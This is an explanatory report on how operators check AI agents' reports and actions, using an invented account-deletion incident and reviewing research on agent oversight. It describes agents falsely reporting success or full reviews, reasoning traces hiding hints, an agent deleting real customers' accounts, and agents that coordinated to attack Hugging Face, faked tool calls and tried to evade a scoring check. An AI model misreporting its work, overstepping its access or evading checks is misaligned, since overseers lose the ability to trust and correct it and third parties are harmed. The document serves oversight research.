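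The same study looked at agents that used personal applications for email, payments and shopping. When a run failed and the agent had recorded a final status, that status was "success" 75.8% of the time. The figure covers older models, such as GPT-4o, and only two agent designs.

An agent can also describe a partial review of documents or code as complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, including one on mathematical proofs and one on a team's planning documents. Each task was small enough for the models to take in fully. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model. Even by this generous standard, agents left files uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not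 disclose the gap.

Agents that claimed a full review without completing one missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding on purpose, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for shorter ones.

Using sub-agents improved the agents' work more than it improved their reports. When the researchers required six of the models to use sub-agents, more runs covered every file. But 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete runs, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap. Dana's report may have a similar weakness. If the sub-agent told the main agent that it had verified the deletion, the main agent could have passed the claim on without checking it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can do this.

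An ordinary obstacle can lead an agent to make a false report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), researchers gave eleven agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks with obstacles such as a failed download. Some agents invented the contents of the missing file, saved them and reported success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found false reports of success among agents that act in simulated physical spaces, including agents that had made no progress. Its researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether a model had misjudged the situation or had reported success only as a way to stop.

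The meaning of "completed" can also be unclear. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents falsely reported completion more often when their tools were removed in the middle of a task. The paper points out that a model may have meant that it had nothing left to do, not that the user's task was finished. An operator who reads "done" cannot tell which the agent means.

### Linking claims to evidence

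To check a report against a log, an operator has to find the entries behind each claim. Several research systems try to link claims to those entries.

An agent can record the evidence for its report as it writes. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the model produces a record alongside each sentence of its answer. The record identifies the tool call that supports the sentence, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from it. The system then checks that the call exists, that the cited text came from it, and that the text supports the sentence in the way the record describes. After training, the model's records were traceable in 93.61% of cases on a test set, but the test used questions about images rather than work that changes data.

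Separate software can also add the links. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside an agent and turns its session into a graph. Some edges connect claims to the work that supports them, and others connect changes to the tests that checked them. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. The graph showed that the original tests covered the function's normal behaviour, while a test added later covered missing data. A language model decides which records belong together, so the links can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records available and describe the graph as an aid to review. They demonstrated it on two sessions but did not measure whether it helps people find errors.

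Hashes can protect an existing link between a claim and its evidence. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that creates a receipt tying the exact words of a claim to its source and to the sequence of events that preceded it. In tests, the software detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps of receipt parts between claims, runs or versions of a source. If the software that recorded the evidence was trustworthy, an intact receipt shows that nobody has moved the evidence, but not that the evidence supports the claim. For example, a receipt could tie the words "verified the result" to a tool result of "412 removed", which doesn't show that the agent verified anything.

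An action claim needs a link to the tool call that performed the action. An outcome claim needs a link to the check that established the outcome, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome claim for which the log contains no such check. Dana's one-sentence report contains both kinds:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence in Dana's log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent listed the matching accounts | The query and its result | The query, with the email domain it used |
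| It removed 412 accounts | The delete command and the database's record of the rows | The command and the output "412 removed" |
| They were test accounts | A check of who used them, such as a search for payments | None; the notes file only describes the domain |
| It verified the result | A query made after the deletion | None |

The third claim is easy to miss because it is a single word, "test", in a statement about an action. It is also the claim that mattered to the 37 customers. If the agent had counted the accounts after the deletion, it could have linked "verified" to a real check, and its claim of verification would have been true. But the count would have shown only that the accounts were gone, not whether they were test accounts.

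Yang and colleagues describe the same error in a report on a software plugin. The agent had started the plugin with a simulated version of its host program and told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung. They propose that a report state what the agent checked, under what conditions, what record supports the claim, and what remains unverified.

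Claims about what an agent did not do are harder to link to the log, since no single log entry can support them. Suppose Dana's agent had added, "I did not contact any customers." The matching rule in the SWE-chat study accepts such a claim if no logged action touches its target. It would have accepted this one because none of the agent's tool calls mentioned the closure emails.

Links also become less reliable as information passes between agents. A sub-agent may summarise a result, and the main agent may summarise that summary for the operator. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, describes reliable links for individual claims in long runs as an unsolved problem.

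Better links would let developers train and test agents on the accuracy of their reports, but a score that only penalises false claims would reward vagueness. "I made some changes to the database" is true, but it would not have helped Dana much. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same run: one that overstates the work, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting.

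## Finding out why the agent acted

Dana would have learned from an accurate report that the agent selected accounts by email domain and had found the domain in a notes file. She would still not have known whether the file caused the agent to delete the 37 customers' accounts or the agent would have deleted them anyway.

When an operator asks why an agent did something, she may mean any of three things:

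| Question | A possible answer in Dana's case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which input led to the action? | The line about the email domain in the notes file | Repeated runs with and without the line |
| What reason did the model state? | "Addresses at this domain are used for tests" | The reasoning trace, messages during the run, later explanations |
| What in the model's training made it respond this way? | Training rewarded finishing tasks more than asking questions | Training records, and experiments on models trained differently |

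The answers can differ. The model might give the accounts' apparent inactivity as its reason for deleting them, even though it would have left them alone without the notes file. Even if the stated reason is correct, another model might have read the same line in that file and asked Dana before deleting anything.

Usually only the developer can investigate a model's training. Dana can give the same task and notes file to a different model, and if that model rarely deletes the customers' accounts, the choice of model matters. But she won't learn which part of the training made the difference.

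### What a reasoning trace offers

Before acting, many models produce text that researchers call a chain of thought or reasoning trace. It can include options the model rejected and doubts it dismissed, which often appear nowhere else in the record. Suppose Dana found this sentence in the trace: "Some of these accounts have recent payments, but the notes say the domain is for tests." This would be good evidence that the agent had seen signs of real customers and continued anyway, which the deletions alone could not show.

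The value of this evidence depends on how faithful the trace is. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which a faithful account accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output. A trace is unfaithful if it includes reasons that played no part in that process or leaves out something that did.

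In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests in which Lanham and colleagues changed a model's reasoning, for example by asking for an answer without any reasoning or by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it. The results varied considerably from task to task.

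### Newer results on faithfulness

Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by inserting hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. The researchers also rewarded a model for choosing the incorrect answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

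Young (2026, *Lie to Me*) used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs on 498 questions, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint and was 35.5% for the type acknowledged least often.

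Small differences between these rates mean little. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, because it is often unclear whether a passing mention counts as an acknowledgement.

In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, which are the text users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions, models and hints, found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of the cases where a hint had changed the result. The figure was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. Length could also explain some of the gap, since the reasoning typically ran to thousands of tokens and the answers are much shorter.

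These experiments used exam questions with one planted hint, so the percentages do not carry over to an agent's work. They do show that Dana has a good reason to investigate the notes file if the reasoning in the trace mentions it, but can't rule the file out just because the reasoning doesn't.

Reasoning text can also affect what an agent does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing this text could strongly redirect an agent's action. It also found that a model could act poorly even when task-relevant information was still available inside it. Dana's agent might therefore have had the information it needed to recognise the customers but not used it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that how much the reasoning influences the answer depends on how difficult the task is.

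Operators often don't see the full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which they consider consistent with summaries rather than the original reasoning. Forty characters is enough for "Checking which accounts match the domain", but leaves no room to add a doubt about recent payments.

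Newer models do not necessarily have more informative traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Asking the agent afterwards

Dana could ask the agent why it deleted the accounts. The scaffold would add her question to the end of the conversation and send it to the model, which would write an answer. The model has no separate memory of making the decision, so it would base its answer on whatever text the scaffold sent.

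The explanation may still be correct, because the model processes much of the same text again and may respond to the same line in the notes file. But the model can also produce a plausible reason for the actions in the trace, as any reader could. If the scaffold has removed the earlier reasoning or replaced part of the conversation with a summary, the model has less evidence than Dana has in her logs.

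METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that lost part of its conversation when its working environment was reset. It later found messages it had sent during the lost period and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. If an investigator had asked why it sent them, it could only have guessed.

Models can also deny that something influenced them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models said they saw no hints in a question, even though the hints had demonstrably affected their answers.

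The wording of the question also matters, because a question like "Did the notes file mislead you?" contains an explanation that the model can agree with. An apology is no more reliable, and the "confession" that followed the PocketOS deletion was also written after the event.

An explanation is most useful when it cites something Dana can check. If the agent replies that it took the domain from line 14 of the notes file, she can confirm that the line exists and the agent read it before the deletion, then test whether the line affected what the agent did. She could also give the trace to an unrelated model and ask the same question. If both models give the same explanation, the agent's answer may contain only what any reader could infer from the trace.

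Dana should withdraw the agent's credential before asking why it acted, since the agent might respond by trying to repair the damage. She should also save the trace before asking, and label the agent's explanation as written after the run, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the original run.

### Replay tests

A replay test can show whether an input affects how often an agent takes an action. In the experiments with hints, researchers ask the same question with and without the hint and compare the answers. For the test accounts, the procedure would be as follows.

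1. Dana restores the files, instructions, settings and database from just before the agent read the notes file. She does this in an isolated copy that contains no working credentials and cannot send email.
2. She makes a second copy and removes the line about the email domain. Everything else stays the same.
3. She decides what to count, for example any run that deletes at least one of the 37 customers' accounts.
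4. She runs the agent many times from each copy. A model can respond differently to the same text, so one run of each would show very little.
5. She compares how often the deletion occurs.

Dana has to restore the conversation to a point before it included the line from the notes file, then let the agents produce everything after that again. If she restored it to just before the deletion, removing the line would change nothing, because the main agent's instruction to the sub-agent would already contain the domain.

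In this invented example, 17 of 20 runs with the line delete customers' accounts, and 3 of 20 runs without it do so. The difference between the rates is

17/20 − 3/20 = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70.

With so few runs, some of this could be chance. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if Dana repeated the whole test, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.113.

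An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.48 to 0.92. A method better suited to samples as small as 20 gives 0.40 to 0.84. Either way, the line makes the deletion much more likely.

Dana also wants to know whether the line caused the original run to delete the real accounts. With the line, 85% of runs delete customers' accounts. At most 15% would have done so without it, so the line was necessary in at least 70 of every 85 harmful runs, or about 82%. If the replay matches the original conditions, the line probably caused the original deletion, although the 82% is an estimate from 40 runs.

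The three runs that deleted customers' accounts without the line in the notes file are worth reading. The agent may have found the domain in an old script, or seen that most addresses there had names like "test1" and assumed the rest were test accounts too. If so, correcting the notes file would reduce the risk, but the agent could still make the same mistake.

Dana can test remedies the same way. In one copy, she could correct the line to say that customers also use the domain. In another, she could add "do not delete accounts with payments" to her original request. These changes test a remedy better than deleting the line does, because an agent may not treat missing evidence as a reason to stop. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) varied the evidence available to agents in six simulated workplaces. Agents sometimes still acted when the researchers withheld decisive support for an action, and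 a conflicting claim from the person making the request affected them more than missing evidence did.

The researchers note that they measured the support visible in the record, not what the model relied on internally. Dana's test would likewise show that the line changes the agent's behaviour, but not what happens inside the model when it reads the line.

### What a replay can miss

A replay is less reliable if the copy differs from what the agent originally worked with. Dana may have last night's backup but not the database as it was at 10:12, or the original notes file but not the contents of a web page the agent visited. When the replay runs can also matter, for example if a script deletes only accounts that have been inactive for 30 days. Dana can start by running the unchanged copy several times. If only 1 of 20 runs repeats the deletion, either the original run was unusual or the copy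 is missing something, and she should find out which before she changes anything.

The model may also have changed. A developer can update or retire it, and a name such as "latest" can point to different versions on different days. If Dana replays an April run in June with a newer model, she learns how the newer model responds to the notes file. That can help her prevent another incident, but it is weaker evidence about what happened in April.

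Causes can also interact. Suppose the project folder also contained a clean-up script with the same email domain, and either the script or the notes file was enough to mislead the agent. Removing only the notes line or only the script might leave the rate at 17 in 20. Dana might then conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would lower the rate to 3 in 20. Two inputs can also cause harm only when both are present. To detect either pattern, she needs to test all four combinations of keeping and removing the two inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each further input she suspects.

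Testing many inputs also makes false alarms more likely. If Dana tested 20 harmless sentences separately, using a threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, she should expect about one of them to seem to have caused the action just by chance. She should repeat any surprising result in new runs before acting on it. The reasoning trace and the agent's own explanation help her choose a few inputs to test.

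### Finding the step that caused a failure

Before running a replay, an investigator has to decide where in the run to look. Software can help by analyzing the trace of a failed run and trying to identify the agent and step responsible. Researchers call this automated process "failure attribution", and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) surveys the work on it.

Zhang and colleagues introduced a widely used benchmark, Who&When, in 2025, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It includes 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive error. A step qualifies if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Several steps may qualify, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the benchmark takes the earliest:

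*i*\* = the smallest *i* for which correcting step *i* would have made the run succeed.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the software picks the marked step. Agent accuracy requires only that the step it picks belongs to the right agent, so it is easier to achieve.

Suppose Dana's main agent read the notes file at step 4, adopted the domain as its rule at step 5 and briefed the sub-agent at step 9, and the sub-agent deleted the accounts at step 18. The decisive error is at step 5. If software identifies step 9 instead, it has the right agent but the wrong step, and Dana would look for the problem in the wording of the briefing rather than in the rule. If it identifies step 18, where the damage occurred, it has both the agent and the step wrong.

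Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error in a trace. The model could read the whole trace at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly decide which half contained the error. At best, it identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the step where the error occurred only 14.2% of the time.

Zhu (2026) reports that StepFinder, a newer method, has higher step accuracy on Who&When than methods that rely on language models. It scores the steps without generating any text, and took 79% less time than the fastest of those methods. But even a method that tripled the starting accuracy of 14.2% would still pick the wrong step in most runs. For now, operators should treat such a method's answer as a suggestion of where to start reading.

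People can also misjudge which step was decisive. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor with 12,326 failed runs, avoids relying on their judgement. Its developers start with a successful run, inject one error and keep the run only if it then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). They therefore know which step caused the failure, much as Dana would after a replay. But real failures may have several causes, and an injected error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

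*BLADE* (2026) tests methods on both natural and injected failures. It removes data that would reveal where an error was injected, and withholds the correct answer to the original task. This puts the methods closer to the position of an operator, who doesn't have the correct answer either.

Even a perfect score would leave part of Dana's question unanswered. The correct answer in these benchmarks is always the agent that made the decisive error, so it cannot be that her request was vague or that a colleague had written a misleading note. The software also works only on runs already known to have failed, and Dana's run looked like a success until a customer complained.

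### Inferring motives from 1,300 transcripts

The hardest investigations involve many agents and more text than people can read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

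OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

The investigators first had to find out how much of the activity these records covered. OpenAI had selected an early set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a broader set and checked it by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their source. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of nearly all the rest. METR concluded that the agents in the broader set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, though because of gaps in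 individual transcripts, the set recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

To study motives, METR had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag the reasons in each. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
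| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model then classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand or gain access to the scoring software, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the scoring software worked rather than by stealing answers.

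The reasoning traces showed that many agents had decided their task was impossible and already had a way to generate the code that would count as a correct answer. They believed the scoring software would also read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained improperly, so they wanted to know how to get past that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Without the traces, investigators would have had trouble identifying this motive, because it rested on a false belief. A log of the agents' actions would probably have suggested that they were looking for answers, since they broke into a company that held private test data.

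The conclusion is still tentative. The tags are based on the agents' reasoning traces, so they share the weaknesses of those traces. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and the 100 agents were not a random sample of those that took part. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and seemed to be trying it in case something useful turned up.

METR also had to rely on other agents to do most of the reading. It spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

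GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. METR did not find the analysis agents lying, but could not rule it out.

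Agents also faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but acknowledged that it might have missed subtler uses.

The investigators couldn't test their explanation by replaying the runs on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The agreed scope did not cover how its training contributed. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why so many followed requests from agents they had just encountered. METR did not investigate this.

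## How well people approve and check agents' work

METR's investigators spent days on a single incident, but most operators have only a few minutes between other tasks, so they would rather catch a mistake early than investigate it later. Dana could have stopped the deletion while the agent was working, or checked the result before a customer complained.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. They found at least four kinds of oversight work, and any of them could have helped Dana:

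| Kind of oversight | What Dana could have done |
|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Used a credential that cannot delete paying customers' accounts |
| Planning with the agent | Asked how it would recognise a test account |
| Watching the run | Stopped it when it adopted the email domain as its rule |
| Reviewing the result | Searched the 412 accounts for recent payments |

The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because developers at other companies hesitated to discuss confidential work. Most had programmed for at least seven years, so people with less experience may find oversight even harder.

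### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows the operator the agent's proposed action and waits for an answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the coding agent originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Having to answer these prompts keeps users from starting a large task and walking away. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

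Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't establish that, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of all requests. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they spot a danger.

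More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

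The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and an engineer might read more carefully when her own production database is involved. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session could be partly due to differences between people, since testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also used the results to support its decision to have the classifier replace most prompts by default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that these reservations are unlikely to make manual approval look reliable.

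Many users had already avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or connect to a database. If Dana had written a rule like that, the sub-agent could have run its deletion script without a prompt.

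A prompt might not have helped her anyway. The command in the experiment was obviously dangerous, whereas hers would have looked like what she had asked for. She needed a prompt that also showed whose accounts they were:

> Delete 412 accounts at mailbox.example? 37 of them have made a payment in the last 90 days. Each account holder will receive an email.

The scaffold would have to query the database and have information about the closure emails to write such a prompt. It could also offer Dana a third choice besides yes and no, such as "delete only the accounts without payments".

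Reviewing a plan takes less of an operator's attention than answering dozens of prompts, and she can still change the approach before any damage occurs. However, the plan has to include the decision that matters. "List the test accounts, delete them, verify the result" is a sensible plan for Dana's task, but it leaves out how the agent will recognise a test account. The agent may be unable to specify that until it has read the notes file.

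### Watching a run and interrupting it

Instead of approving each action, an operator can let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how Claude Code users changed their approach as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. They also interrupted more often: new users did so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

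Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving every step to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if users paid no more attention than before. Users who approve each step can refuse an action at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The interruption rate also does not measure how many mistakes went uninterrupted.

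A language model classified users' reasons for interrupting. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Interruptions therefore only partly measure how often people catch errors.

People also have to interrupt in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a database can delete 412 accounts in less than a second. Dana could have prevented the deletion only by stopping the agent earlier, when it settled on the email domain. During a long run, she might not be watching. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

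The agent can also stop by itself to ask a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 13% of these stops, it asked about a vague or incomplete request. These stops depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure. Dana's agent had found a note that seemed to settle what a test account was, so it may have had no question to ask.

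In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company supervise an agent while running three tasks at once. The participants used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. They could edit the agent's plan, watch the browser live, take control of it and approve important actions.

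Despite these controls, many results were wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

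In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order. The browser, which was also on the screen, showed only two in the cart, but the participant believed the log.

Watching three tasks at once is difficult, but people want to use these systems that way. Eight of the twelve participants said they would like to leave the agent running while they did something else. One described losing track of what the agent was doing and then wondering what had happened.

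### Taking part in the agent's decisions

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, instead of reviewing the finished work. They built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses after each important step and shows the user an explanation, the formula and the cells it affects. The user can then ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative while keeping the original.

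The researchers first tested a simpler version with eight people. Participants liked following the work step by step but hesitated to change anything because they could not predict how a correction would affect later steps. They also found too many pauses tiring. The researchers therefore made PISTA pause only when it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that later steps depend on. It groups smaller operations together.

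In the main study, 16 people each did one 15-minute financial task with PISTA and another with a plain agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. These were the results:

| Measure | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a prompt, in words | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Details in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

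Participants could explain the agent's work in significantly more detail after using PISTA, and they felt more in control. They wrote shorter prompts because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. But they met almost the same share of requirements as with the plain agent, and the number of problems detected includes some that the software found. The paper gives two different averages for the number of prompts per PISTA session, 3.18 and 2.19, though both are below the plain agent's 4.00.

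Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors they would have missed in a later review. They base this on participants' own accounts, since nobody reviewed the same errors afterwards. The comparison also favoured PISTA because its users had explanations, visible formulas and suggested questions, while users of the plain agent had a summary. To separate the value of taking part from the value of better information, researchers would have to give a group of reviewers the same explanations after the run ended.

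PISTA's effect on trust is also hard to judge. The researchers consider the extra trust well founded because participants had checked the steps themselves. But one participant felt less need to be thorough because they trusted PISTA more. If trust rises while the results stay the same, people may check less without having a better reason to.

When one formula changes 500 cells, PISTA displays the formula instead of highlighting every cell. Sabouri and colleagues call this display of the operation behind a change a semantic diff. It could help operators whether they take part in the agent's work or review it later. Dana, for example, could see one line, "Delete every account at mailbox.example created before March," and judge that rule much faster than a list of 412 names. The display should also include the accounts that don't fit the rule's purpose, such as those with payments.

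### Displays for checking a finished run

Reading a full trace is slow. Participants found Magentic-UI's traces wordy and repetitive, and many looked only at the final answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter displays and tested them with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The Flowchart showed the agent's steps as linked boxes. The Citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

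| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the general approach but not how well the agent carried out each step. Dana's agent also followed a reasonable process when it listed the accounts, deleted them and reported back, but the rule it used to make the list was wrong.

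The Specification removed the process altogether, which caused other difficulties. Its users opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display, and some said they had lost the context. They wanted an overview that let them move quickly to the details.

The researchers then built an interface that linked the Specification to the full trace. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used this interface for four answers and the ordinary trace display for the other four.

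To compare the two, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 270.8 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 229.6 seconds with the new one. The combined standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, and the correction was about 0.97, so

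*g* = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

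The intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 out of 48 with the new interface. The averages in the paper imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. The two extra correct verdicts came from right answers that people using the ordinary display had rejected. The new interface therefore did not help this group catch more errors, and people who missed an error were more confident that there was none when they used it than when they used the ordinary display.

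Its design may explain some of that confidence. A green check mark appeared beside each requirement that the agent had met, and the researchers placed these marks by following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly said that a requirement was complete, the interface repeated the error as a check mark. A similar display of Dana's run might look like this:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Requirement: accounts created before March | ✓ |
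| Requirement: test accounts only | ✓ |
| Assumption: every address at mailbox.example belongs to a tester | — |

The second check mark would be wrong, but the assumption below it is what Dana most needs to see, and an ordinary trace would not have drawn her attention to it. Participants valued the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. They also wanted displays to show what the agent had looked for and not found, and which alternatives it had passed over. For Dana, the most useful such entry would be that the agent never checked for payments.

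The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand. In a real product, software would have to write them, and it could leave out the assumption that matters.

### Checks that reveal a mistake

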